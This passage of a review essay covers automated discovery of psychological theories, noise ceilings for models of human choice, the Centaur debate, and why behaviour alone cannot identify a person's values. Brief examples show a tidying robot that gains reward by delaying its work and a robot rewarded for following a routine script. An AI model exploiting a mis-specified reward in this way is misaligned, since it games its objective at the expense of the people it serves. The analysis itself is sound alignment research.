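Prystawski and colleagues ran the whole process three times, with three rounds of 40 people in each run. Each round of data took less than an hour to collect. Every run produced a model that beat the four they had adapted from the literature, though only slightly in the third. On the pooled data, the best new model explained 66% of the variance in the average answers, compared with 56% for the best of the original four.

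*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoCog, a system that compares theories two at a time. Each theory is a written explanation with a program attached. AutoCog designs experiments for which the two theories make different predictions, collects answers from people, and replaces or revises the theory that matches the answers less well. To measure the match, it simulates each theory and compares the share of simulated people who choose each option with the real share, without fitting parameters to each person. This makes the cycle faster and overfitting less likely, but a theory can match the averages without describing any individual.

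In the first run, 250 people chose between products that experts of different reliability had marked as good or bad. The winning theory raises each expert's reliability to a power that varies from person to person, then adds up the weights of the experts who approve. A power of 0 gives every expert equal weight, which is tallying, and a power of 1 gives the weighted-additive rule. With a power of 5, four experts with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 get weights of 0.590, 0.328, 0.168 and 0.078. The first expert then outweighs the other three together, so the theory behaves like take-the-best. On an older data set from another laboratory, the winning theory's average squared error was 0.038, against 0.054 for the best of the three standard rules.

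A second run replaced the good-or-bad marks with numerical ratings. Two theories tied. In one, each extra point on a rating adds less than the point before. In the other, people treat any rating above some threshold as good enough. The researchers chose the first after looking at plots of the predictions, because the threshold theory predicted a nearly 50–50 choice for more than half of the pairs. The system had run by itself until this choice, which was the most important decision of the run.

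They then preregistered predictions and tested 100 new people. When one option was a point better low on the scale and the other was a point better high on the scale, people chose the first 58% of the time, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that raising all the ratings weakens a preference. The preference fell from 77% to 75%, but the confidence interval includes no change. They compared the theory only with the three standard rules. A person who is satisfied with any rating of 1 or more would also prefer ratings of 1 and 4 to ratings of 0 and 5, so the main result doesn't rule out the threshold theory that had tied for first place.

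Both groups also tested their systems on simulated choices, where they knew the right answer. *ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) used only simulated choices. Its system uses small, sparse neural networks as models instead of code, and designs reward schedules on which the networks' predictions differ most.

| System | Simulated choosers | People |
|---|---|---|
| AUTO-PSYCH | Came closer to the true model than the best starting model did, for four models from the literature and four implausible ones | 360, in nine experiments |
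| AutoCog | Recovered the standard rules when choices had no noise, and less well with more noise | 250 in the first run, as many in the second, and 100 in the follow-up |
| ATLAS | Needed 5 to 10 times fewer experiments than random schedules did, for two kinds of learner | None |

The saving in ATLAS may be smaller with people. A simulated learner can take part in 100 experiments without getting tired or changing its strategy, while a researcher would have to spread them over many people who differ from one another. Éltető and colleagues also cite earlier work in which random experiments worked better than chosen ones because all the candidate models were wrong. A system that runs only experiments on which its own models disagree can miss behaviour that none of them predicts.

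### Old theories and new ones

Much of what these searches find was probably already in the LLMs' training data. Forgetting and separate learning rates had long been in the psychology literature. Rmus and colleagues note that GeCCo's one-parameter program resembles a 2018 account that treats tallying and take-the-best as extremes of a single method. AutoCog later arrived at a similar model. Jagadish and colleagues argue that AutoCog's LLM cannot have copied GeCCo's program, which came out after the LLM's training data ended, but the 2018 account was already in print. Prystawski and colleagues describe their discoveries as largely "conservative revisions" of the models they started from.

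Simulated choosers with odd rules are a better test of whether a search can go beyond the literature. AUTO-PSYCH recovered rules that no psychologist would propose, such as judging a sequence more random the more heads it has. It recovered these more accurately than the models from the literature, perhaps because the odd rules were simpler. AutoCog needed at most five cycles to find a chooser that alternates, but up to 20 to approximate one that relies on a single expert or one that goes against what most strategies would choose. LLMs can therefore find an unfamiliar rule when no familiar one fits the data, but they try the familiar ones first, which makes the search slower and, with real people, more expensive.

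The best candidate for a new finding is that each extra rating point counts for less than the last, since the researchers tested this on new people. The principle itself is old, as the value of money flattens in the same way in prospect theory. AutoCog added evidence that it also applies to expert ratings, where the three standard rules don't allow for it.

Repeating a search can also give a different theory. Two of the three AUTO-PSYCH runs ended with the theory that people compare a sequence with a mental prototype of randomness. The third ended with the theory that people weigh whether a fair coin or a more regular process produced the sequence, and distrust sequences split too evenly between heads and tails. The winning models made similar predictions, so the data hardly distinguish them. Prystawski and colleagues also worry that scientists everywhere may overlook the same alternatives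 if they rely on the same few LLMs. AUTO-PSYCH and AutoCog already both use Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A designer who only needs predictions can keep several models and average over them. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) does this for chemical reactions and blood glucose, and scores the result on new experiments rather than on whether it found the one true mechanism. A researcher who wants to know whether a person was planning can't use this approach.

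### Reading the winning programs

The winning programs are short, usually well under a hundred lines with a handful of parameters, and someone who knows the task can follow them. AUTO-PSYCH encourages this by adding a small penalty for each line of code. Early versions still produced models that mixed many rules of thumb and expressed no particular idea about the mind, so Prystawski and colleagues told the LLM to put a single hypothesis in each model.

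Short code can still be misleading. The best program that DisCo evolved for the two-step task from a nearly empty start comes with a note that it accounts for the probabilities of first choices leading to each screen, but it never uses them. It also keeps one value for each second-stage option regardless of the screen, so the left-hand option has the same value on the pink screen as on the blue one. When it updates the first choice, it looks up the screen's number in this same list and so uses an option's value as the screen's value. This is almost certainly a programming mistake. The program passed all four validity checks, and all five runs from that start predicted new participants better than the simplified mixture of habit and planning did.

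AutoCog has a similar weakness. It checks that each program runs and predicts the data, but not that the program does what the written theory claims. A reader who trusts the theory may then believe something about people that the winning program does not implement. Reading the code line by line can reveal the mismatch, but DisCo can produce 200 programs in the time it takes to check a few this way, so in practice people will read only the winning programs.

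## How much of human choice symbolic models miss

A program found by automated search may beat the older models and still leave much of people's behaviour unexplained. To find out how much, a researcher needs an estimate of the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach. This ceiling is below a perfect score because people answer the same question differently on different occasions.

### The noise ceiling

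Suppose someone makes many choices between two options and, whenever a choice comes up again, gives their usual answer 76% of the time. A model that always predicts the usual answer is right 76% of the time. No model can do better unless it knows something more about the occasion, such as the person's mood. For this person, a model with 75% accuracy is nearly complete. For someone who gives their usual answer 98% of the time, the same accuracy is poor. One can express the difference as the share of the predictable variation that the model captures:

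share captured = (model's score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The model captures 96% (25/26) of what is predictable about the first person and 52% (25/48) of what is predictable about the second, measured against a baseline of guessing. These shares depend on the baseline. If the first person picks the left-hand option 70% of the time, a model that always predicts "left" is 70% accurate, and using that model as the baseline lowers the first person's share to 83% (5/6).

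Asking people the same questions twice gives a direct estimate of the ceiling on a model's accuracy. Someone who gives their usual answer with probability p will give the same answer both times with probability p² + (1 − p)², so agreement on 64% of repeated questions implies a ceiling of about 76%. In one of the kidney studies, people departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on the most divisive comparisons, so a model that makes one fixed prediction per comparison could be right on those at most 86% to 88% of the time.

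This method doesn't work for learning tasks, where the same history rarely occurs twice. Researchers instead train a flexible neural network on many choices and use its score to estimate the ceiling. If the network predicts new choices better than a symbolic model, the symbolic model is missing something predictable. A tie is harder to interpret, because both models may be missing the same thing.

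### Ten thousand gambles

For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier data set. They trained a series of neural networks, most of them restricted by the assumptions of a family of theories. One network must follow expected utility theory but can learn any shape for the utility function. Another also learns how people weight probabilities, as in prospect theory. The least restricted network receives all the numbers that describe both gambles and can combine them in any way.

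The table shows how often each model predicted which gamble most people chose, on pairs it had not seen. The shares are scaled so that guessing scores 0% and the unrestricted network scores 100%.

| Model | Accuracy | Share captured |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned utility function | 81.4% | 90% |
| Prospect theory with learned functions | 82.3% | 93% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% | 98% |
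| Unrestricted network | 84.8% | 100% |

A tougher baseline, such as always choosing the gamble that pays more on average, would lower the first three shares. The learned functions also predicted better than any formula theorists had proposed for the same two families. None of 21 other well-known theories beat prospect theory. But the theorists' formulas tended to beat the networks when there was only as much data as earlier experiments had provided. Their theories may have been about as complicated as the data of the time could support.

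The largest gain came from letting the utility of an outcome depend on the outcomes of the competing gamble, which meant dropping the assumption that each gamble has a value independent of the alternative. Letting utility depend on the other outcomes in the same gamble hardly helped. Peterson and colleagues built the dependence on the competing gamble into the mixture of theories, a model with two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities. One utility function treats gains and losses alike, while the other shows loss aversion. Two neural networks take both gambles as input and determine how to blend the functions. Readers can inspect the four functions, but the rule for blending them is still a neural network.

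Prospect theory is only 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the unrestricted network, but the reason for the gap matters for inferring values from choices. If a gamble's value depends on which gamble it is paired with, a system cannot learn one value for each gamble and use it in every new pair, which is the same problem as with the decoy flat.

### Networks with a handful of units

In learning tasks, a recurrent network carries one number per unit from trial to trial, much as a Q-learner carries a value for each option. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) compared networks with classical models that carry the same number of values. The data sets came from monkeys, rats, mice and people, and the networks predicted choices better in all of them. One to four units were enough for the animals' choices. People's tasks had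 more options, and the best fit to their choices needed 5 to 20 units, though networks with two to four units still beat classical models of the same size.

The networks and the classical models are the same size only in memory. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, while the classical models have 2 to 10 parameters. To check that this flexibility did not give the networks an unfair advantage, Ji-An and colleagues simulated learners that followed classical models. On the simulated choices, the networks only matched the model that generated them, so their better performance on real choices suggests that the classical models are missing something.

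Fitting the networks' many weights takes a lot of data. The networks needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per individual to outperform the classical models, but the people in these experiments had completed only 150 to 200. The researchers therefore trained one large network on everyone's data, then trained a tiny network for each individual to copy the large one's probabilities. For one mouse, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. Like a hierarchical model, the method uses data from other individuals to compensate for having few trials from any one of them.

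When a network has a single unit, a researcher can plot how much each outcome changes the learner's preference against that preference's current strength. A fixed learning rate produces a straight line. The networks' plots showed that learning rates vary and that the tendency to repeat choices depends on the current preference, and a modeller can write both into an equation. Nobody can read a 20-dimensional plot this way, so the method is hardest to interpret when it models human choices, which need the most units.

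### Centaur

Both of these projects trained networks for particular tasks, whereas Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained one model for many tasks in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text to make a dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. They created their model, Centaur, by training Meta's LLM Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the text before it.

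On participants whose data was left out of training, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44 per choice (lower is better), compared with 0.56 for the models psychologists had designed for the individual tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means the models typically gave probabilities of about 0.64, 0.57 and 0.56 to the choices people made. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also behaved plausibly when its own earlier choices were fed back to it. In the two-step task, some of its runs looked like pure habit, some like pure planning and some like a mixture, as people's do.

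Part of Centaur's lead may arise because Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model with a single set of parameter values for everyone. Centaur wasn't trained on data from the test participants either, but its input includes each person's earlier choices, so it can adjust to someone who learns slowly or often repeats a choice. A Q-learning model with fixed parameters updates its value estimates during the task but keeps the same learning rate. Fitting the specialised models' parameters to the first half of each person's choices and scoring both kinds of model on the second half would show how much of the gap is due to missing mechanisms and how much to differences between people.

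### Revising a model where it fails

A network that predicts better than a symbolic model can also help researchers improve that model. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) developed a way to do this using data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The site collected about 40 million decisions from over 200 countries. A simple list of the features in these dilemmas has more than 11,000 three-way combinations, too many to examine by hand.

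Many of a model's largest errors are due to chance, so they are an unreliable guide to which terms are missing. If 60% of people would spare the first group, eight or more people in a sample of ten will choose to spare it about one time in six. A network trained on all the dilemmas averages out this chance variation. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared their readable model with the network's predictions instead of the raw answers. Where the two differ most, people's choices are probably predictable, but the readable model fails to predict them. The researcher looks for a pattern in these cases, adds a term and repeats the comparison. On the Moral Machine data, this led to a better model, with added principles about characteristics such as age and sex. They also found several new effects, which they confirmed separately, including one concerning the age at which people hold someone responsible.

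The method normally needs a huge data set for each task, but Binz and colleagues could use Centaur as the network. They tried it on fewer than 100 people who did a product task like AutoCog's, in which four experts approved or disapproved of each product. An LLM suggested that people count approvals and use the best expert only to break ties. As an equation, this scored an AIC of 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The researchers then inspected the ten choices with the largest gap between the two models. In these, people had picked the product with fewer approvals but the support of a better expert. The revised model gives each expert a weight:

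weight = σ × (1, ½, ¼ or ⅛, from the best expert to the worst) + (1 − σ) × 1

If only the best expert approves of product A and only the two worst approve of B, A scores 1 and B scores 2 − 1.625σ. A person with σ above about 0.62 will therefore tend to choose A. The revised model's AIC was 71.7, about the same as Centaur's.

Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two rules of thumb rather than follow a weighted-additive rule. The equation can't establish this, because the average of two sets of weights is also a set of weights. Someone with σ at 0.5 makes the same choices as someone who gives the experts weights of 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56. The improvement over the original weighted rule may come from letting each person's weights fall off at their own rate.

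*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus et al., 2025) automated the inspection on the same task. In each round, software picks out the choices that Centaur predicts better than the current model does, with a threshold of 0.05 in log-likelihood (a probability of 0.64 against 0.60 is enough). An LLM reads these choices and the current model's code, then rewrites the code. After five rounds, the average AIC over 30 runs was 80.7, and the best was 71.7. Many of the new models gave extra weight to the best expert. The final scores come from the same choices that guided the revisions, so a test on new people would be more convincing.

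This task has only four yes-or-no features, and one extra parameter closes nearly the whole gap. Such a fix may not work for harder tasks. *Machine learning for modeling human decisions* uses results from computational learning theory to argue that converting a predictive model into a readable one of similar accuracy is sometimes intractable, meaning no practical amount of computing would be enough.

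### The dispute over Centaur

If Centaur is to serve as the standard for other models, it matters how it makes its predictions. In 2025 Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu reported that Centaur kept much of its accuracy on some tasks when the text contained only the earlier choices. Many people repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can predict some choices without information about the options. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, and found that Centaur often still predicted what people had done under the original instructions, even though people usually act differently when they are told to do something else.

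Each of those studies covered four experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

| Text the model receives | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| Minimal instructions, with what people saw and won replaced by phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −12% |
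| Minimal instructions and earlier choices only | −26% |

A negative figure means that the model did worse than guessing. The results are good evidence that these models rely on what participants saw and what happened after each choice, contrary to the claim that they use only the sequence of choices. But the models were not trained on text altered in this way, which may explain some of the drop in performance. Training a new model on choices alone would show how well earlier choices predict later ones. The result for missing instructions is closer to what Liu and Ding found, since the models lost only 16% of their advantage without them.

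Even if Centaur used every part of the text as people do, another objection would remain. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms and rule some behaviour out. No serious theory allows memories that become easier to recall as time passes, yet the same training method could probably fit data from imaginary people with such memories. This objection concerns what the method could have learned from other data, so testing Centaur after training on human data doesn't answer it. In one such test, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur correctly predicted 64% of human responses in economic games but only 35% of an artificial player's, much as people do. LLMs that search for programs can fit a similarly wide range of behaviour, but a reader can see a strange rule in a program's code.

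Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested LLMs other than Centaur on the two-step task. These LLMs had no special training on human choices and only a description of the task to consult, yet in some comparisons they fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Da Pelo and colleagues warn against an "ascription fallacy", the mistake of concluding that a machine and a person produce a behaviour in the same way just because both produce it. The LLMs may also have learned from published papers how people play this task.

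Centaur's defenders largely accept that it is not a theory. Oh and Gobet say that their own models specify no mechanism and do not explain how a choice comes about. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) defend a narrower use of Centaur, as a substitute for human participants. They ran AutoCog with it for 25 cycles on the version of the product task with numerical ratings. On ten experiments with people, the two theories AutoCog ended with had average squared errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 for take-the-best and 0.161 for tallying. Theories that AutoCog had developed from those ten experiments had an error of 0.018.

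Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator used in this way can reproduce behaviour imperfectly, as long as it captures whatever distinguishes the competing theories. The result is encouraging, but take-the-best and tallying ignore the size of the ratings, so they are easy to outperform here. The LLM that wrote the theories might also have produced good ones with a much worse simulator. Running the same search on Llama without Centaur's training would show how much Centaur contributed.

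### What Centaur can still measure

A model's reliance on a shortcut matters less when the model is used to estimate the noise ceiling than when it is used as a theory. If people's habit of repeating choices helps Centaur predict new participants, the habit is real, and a complete symbolic model should include it.

Oh and Gobet provide the best evidence on where such a ceiling applies. On new participants in 38 Psych-101 tasks, eight of their models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all scored between 0.509 and 0.537, as did their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. Each doubling of the training data also helped less than the one before. One would expect these results near a ceiling, but the models share their data and training method, so they could all miss the same patterns. On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, the same eight models scored between 0.788 and 1.033, and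 larger models did better, with no sign that the improvement was levelling off. Oh and Gobet therefore trust the ceiling for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101 and consider it unvalidated elsewhere.

Jagadish and colleagues set similar limits on using Centaur in place of human participants. They recommend returning to human participants once the competing theories make similar predictions, or once the experiments move away from Centaur's training data. Researchers who want to distinguish between two good theories, or to study something new, will therefore soon need people again.

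### New tasks, different people and ordinary life

Scores on familiar experiments are a poor guide to how well a model transfers to new ones. Neural networks did better in the few direct tests, but not well enough to look reliable. Binz and colleagues tested models on a version of the two-step task with a story about magic carpets, while Psych-101 includes only a spaceship version. Centaur scored 0.51 and the mixture of habit and planning scored 0.61, where lower is better. They also tried a task with three options, when the most similar task in Psych-101 has two. Centaur scored 0.42, while the specialised model, using parameters from the two-option task, scored 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 expected from guessing. Nobody refitted the specialised model to the new task, so this test can't show whether its equation was wrong or only its parameter values.

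Training like Centaur's also transfers less well than these results suggest. All 14 models that Oh and Gobet trained beat the best untrained LLM in their study on Psych-101 tasks, but only three did so on the 18 experiments outside Psych-101. Oh and Gobet had no specialised models to compare on those experiments, so the results don't show how a symbolic model would have done.

Researchers have measured differences between people mostly within single tasks. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the mixture of theories to individuals, its average squared error on new choices was 0.058, 8% lower than the 0.063 of the best standard version of prospect theory. A model selected on the choices of crowds was therefore also somewhat better at predicting individuals. But neither Psych-101 nor its larger successor, Psych-201, follows participants from one experiment to another, so neither can show whether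 somebody who learns slowly in one task also learns slowly in the next. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 neglects information such as age and personality and draws mainly on Western, educated and relatively wealthy populations. An assistant that used it to make a first guess about a new user would be relying mainly on data from those populations.

Evidence from outside experiments is scarcer still. Oh and Gobet describe a 2023 study by Ionatan Kuperwajs and colleagues, who trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of a game called four-in-a-row. The networks revealed systematic failures in a model of how players search for moves, and these failures had not been visible in the raw data. The players were not in a laboratory, but a game has fixed rules, a known goal and a complete record of every move. Somebody deciding whether to change jobs may consider options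 that no observer has listed and may never make the same choice again, so researchers would have no repeated answers from which to estimate a ceiling.

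## Why the same behaviour fits many different values

A system could not infer what a person wants from a model of their choices alone, even if the model predicted those choices as well as any model could in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer is free to choose the planner. They also argue that preferring simple explanations does not lead the observer to the right explanation.

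### Three explanations for a cup of tea

Nora's office offers tea and coffee every afternoon, and she always takes tea. Here are three ways to split her behaviour into a reward function and a planner:

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Prediction | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes tea and chooses well | 1 | −1 | Take the drink with the higher reward | Tea | Tea |
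| She likes coffee and always chooses badly | −1 | 1 | Take the drink with the lower reward | Tea | Coffee |
| She has no preference and follows a rule | 0 | 0 | Take tea, whatever the rewards | Tea | Either |

Watching her for longer does not help. If she takes coffee on days when the tea is cold, an observer can make each explanation fit by changing the reward for cold tea or adding a clause to the rule. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so further experiments on behaviour could add nothing.

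The proof is short. A planner p and a reward function R fit a policy π if p(R) = π. To make an arbitrary reward function fit Nora, define a planner that returns her policy whatever reward function it receives. As with the commuter, reversing two signs gives the explanation in which she chooses badly. If −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A helper who brings coffee to a tea lover loses 2 points compared with bringing tea. A helper who chooses by tossing a coin loses 1 point on average, whichever drink the person prefers. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that no strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss. Whatever a system does, under some reward function it loses at least half as much as it would lose by making the worst possible mistake.

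### Choosing the simplest explanation

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour has a million characters. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour also reproduce it once a short instruction applies the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much shorter than a million characters. The third explanation of Nora is the million-character program with "reward = 0" added, so its length is within a few characters of the minimum. The same is true of the explanation that the person gets a point for taking whatever action the program outputs and always takes the action with the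 most points.

The true explanation also has a reversed version of about the same length, because "take the lowest" is as short as "take the highest" and a list of costs is as short as a list of rewards. This assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could be designed to give the true explanation a one-character name.

The argument's remaining step is the claim that the true split is clearly longer than the false ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. A sensible split has to state how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible split must separate the taste for chocolate from the influence of the digits, while a split that says "she follows a rule"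 needs no such detail. They add that people disagree about what counts as a bias, and that thousands of years of thought about rationality have not produced a formula.

These arguments show that the true split is complicated, but a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one. If a brain stores what it wants separately from how it plans, the shortest program for its behaviour may have the same two parts. The rule explanation would then be that program plus one unnecessary line. This is a serious objection to the conjecture, but it does not affect the reversed twin, and a system that assigns equal probability to a reward function and its opposite has no reason to prefer one action over another.

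Having several explanations that fit the same observations is a bigger problem for a helper than for a physicist. One might worry that the argument would also undermine physics, since a bare list of everything that happens would fit every observation as well as the laws of nature do. But physicists test their theories by prediction, and two theories that agree about every possible experiment serve equally well for that. A helper uses the reward function to recommend things the person would not have done alone, and the three explanations of Nora disagree about what to recommend.

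Other measures of simplicity don't remove the problem. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the rule, which takes no longer to run than the behaviour it copies. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally long excludes the explanations above, but not one that uses the rule in half of all situations and a reward for obeying the program in the other half.

### More people, more words and a look inside

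Modelling many people together can separate what they share from what differs between them, but it does not identify what they want. Suppose a thousand people share a planner that takes 10,000 characters to write, and each person's tastes take another 100. The whole program is 110,000 characters long, whereas a separate 1,000-character rule for each person would take a million. The shorter program has a common part and a personal part, which could be read as a planner and a reward function. But the personal part could equally be a list of what each person dislikes, with a common planner that seeks out the worst option. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) accepts that his result still applies when a system knows the policies of all humans.

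He makes the same argument about speech. If Nora says "I prefer tea", a system that knows her policy could have predicted those words without believing them, just as a voter can predict what a dishonest politician will say. Even a psychology paper on preferences is only more human behaviour to a system that doesn't yet know what a preference is.

Regret seems more promising because it shows a conflict within a person's behaviour. The smoker who wishes to quit buys cigarettes but disapproves of buying them. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests using such conflicts systematically. A preference should affect both what people do and what they approve of, while many biases affect one more than the other. For example, people discount the future more steeply in their choices than in what they say they want. Martin thinks using these conflicts would reduce the number of assumptions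 a system needs, though by how much is an empirical question. Somebody still has to decide which side of the conflict reflects the bias, because a person who approves of giving to charity but never gives may be weak-willed or may only want to sound generous.

Brain data differs from all of these because it contains information beyond the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a hand that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is betting very confidently. If Alice wants money, she calls because she estimates from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she also calls, because she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the winning pair. Her action is the same in both cases, but someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell which goal she had.

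This works in theory because the two programs have variables with names such as "probability of winning". The activity in a brain scan has no such labels, so a researcher has to decide which activity counts as wanting and which as expecting, and cannot tell from the scan alone.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that nobody can deduce these assumptions from observation alone. One such assumption is that people usually choose what is better for them. It rules out the interpretation in which Nora loves coffee, but it leaves open how often people choose badly, and when.

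Most people agree that someone who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that a drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. *Humans interpreting humans* attributes this agreement to the similar mental machinery that people use to understand themselves and one another. It proposes assuming that one person's view of another's preferences and rationality is evidence about both. A commenter objects that what people take to be their goals may only be signals. People also disagree in some cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

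Another candidate is resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that, unlike simplicity, this assumption may avoid the ambiguity. It makes Nora unlikely to put careful thought into getting the wrong drink, and it gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann earlier considered a version that treats biases as good solutions to problems in our ancestors' environment, but objected that it would be extremely hard to carry out and would assume that human goals are roughly evolution's goals.

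How many assumptions a system needs is an open question. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases are enough to give the system a rough idea of what a preference is, which it can then refine using novels and psychology papers. In his pessimistic scenario, the categories are too tangled for a few examples to separate. He argues that the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices is formally very close to a taste, and much less like racial bias or hindsight bias. The system would then sort the labelled cases correctly but make large errors elsewhere. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the question would be badly defined.

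LLMs can often distinguish biases from preferences much as people would, which gives the optimistic scenario some support. But they learned to do this from text in which people had already applied the labels. Treating an LLM's answers as the truth about somebody's preferences is itself a normative assumption.

Armstrong's own proposal starts from partial preferences. Each is a simple comparison, such as being rich rather than poor, together with the mental model the person used to make it. The normative assumption is that these comparisons count as what people want, and it relies on what happens inside the mind as well as on behaviour. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, the system would rank preferences about preferences ("I wish I cared less about money") above ordinary ones, then combine them all from the top down into one utility function.

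That post is sympathetic to the aim but objects that the scheme has too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, large models with few such parts eventually performed best. The post also doubts that people are good guides to how their preferences should fit together, since they often state principles that would be disastrous in practice. A commenter suggests a simpler method, in which the system finds every reasonable generalisation of what people have said, constructs cases where these give different answers, and asks people about them. This would work well for everyday matters. The post's author replies that people's answers about the far future are contradictory and poorly thought out, so asking more questions would not settle what an AI system should do there.

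### When the planner is known

A researcher can avoid some of this difficulty by getting people to use a known planner. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people can be influenced to express preferences the way a learning algorithm assumes. This could help when people rate outputs for a developer, but not when a system observes them in ordinary life.

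Even when the planner is fixed, behaviour usually fits more than one reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this partial identifiability and work out exactly which reward functions remain for three common planners: perfect rationality, the softmax rule and a variant that adds a bonus for randomness. This ambiguity is milder than in Nora's case, because the planner rules out many reward functions, including the exact opposite of the true one whenever the person prefers one option to another.

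Suppose Omar always takes the option with the best average result, and he goes to work by taxi, which is worth 3 points to him. Half the buses are crowded, and he can't tell which until he has boarded. An empty bus may be worth 4 points to him and a crowded one 0, or he may not mind crowds and value any bus at 2. A bus averages 2 points under either reward function, so both predict that he will take the taxi, and the taxi is the better choice under both. The ambiguity is harmless as long as both reward functions favour the same option. If the company then adds buses and only one in ten is crowded, the average rises to 3.6 under the first reward function, which makes the bus the better choice, but it stays at 2 under the second, so the taxi is still better.

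Other ambiguities work in the same way:

| What behaviour leaves open | Harmless while | Harmful once |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all of Omar's rewards are twice as large | The system serves only Omar | It weighs his gains against somebody else's |
| Whether every minute brings 10 extra points | All options take equally long | One option takes longer than another |
| How much Omar minds a crowded bus | Half the buses are crowded | That share changes |
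| What a train would be worth to him | There is no train | A line opens |

The extra points matter for a robot that tidies a room. If it loses a point each minute, it hurries, but if somebody adds 10 points per minute, it gains 9 points for every minute it delays finishing.

Assuming a softmax planner with a known β removes the ambiguity about the scale of the rewards. If β is 1 and the taxi is worth 1 point more to Omar than the bus is on average, he takes the taxi 73% of the time. If all his rewards were doubled, he would take it 88% of the time. We still cannot tell from his choices how much he minds crowds. Skalse and Abate allow the reward to depend on what an action leads to, as it does here, and find ambiguity that earlier analyses could not represent.

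Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining observations from several environments reduces this kind of ambiguity. Watching Omar for a few mornings with the new buses, for example, would show how much he minds crowds. This doesn't work for Nora, because her planner is unknown and all three explanations of her behaviour would fit in every environment. The method also requires a new environment that can be observed. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* gives the example of wanting to stay healthy. Today, a system that values health and one that values keeping certain organs in good condition would recommend much the same things. If technology could replace those organs, their recommendations would differ, but nobody can yet observe what people would choose in that situation.

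Skalse and Abate add that a system that only imitates a person can use an inferred reward function that differs from the person's real one, as long as it helps the system imitate them.

### Scripts that name no goal

A script, like the third explanation of Nora's behaviour, is a rule with no reward. ROTE is biased towards short programs, which favours explanations of this kind. This is not a problem when a robot only has to predict someone's next step.

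The obvious way to turn the script into a goal is to give the robot a point for every action the script predicts. In the example of the father who carries toys from the floor to the chairs, this would reward the robot for the routine and not for a clean floor. The robot would keep moving toys to the chairs even when a toy box was nearer and the vacuum cleaner was broken.

If the father starts using a nearby toy box, his old script no longer fits, but a longer one that sends him to the nearest chair or box does. That script doesn't include a goal either. After enough such changes, a plan may be a much shorter description of what he does than a script. To conclude that he wants a clear floor, the observer also has to assume that people who behave as if they had a goal usually have it.

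### Whether values fit into a reward function

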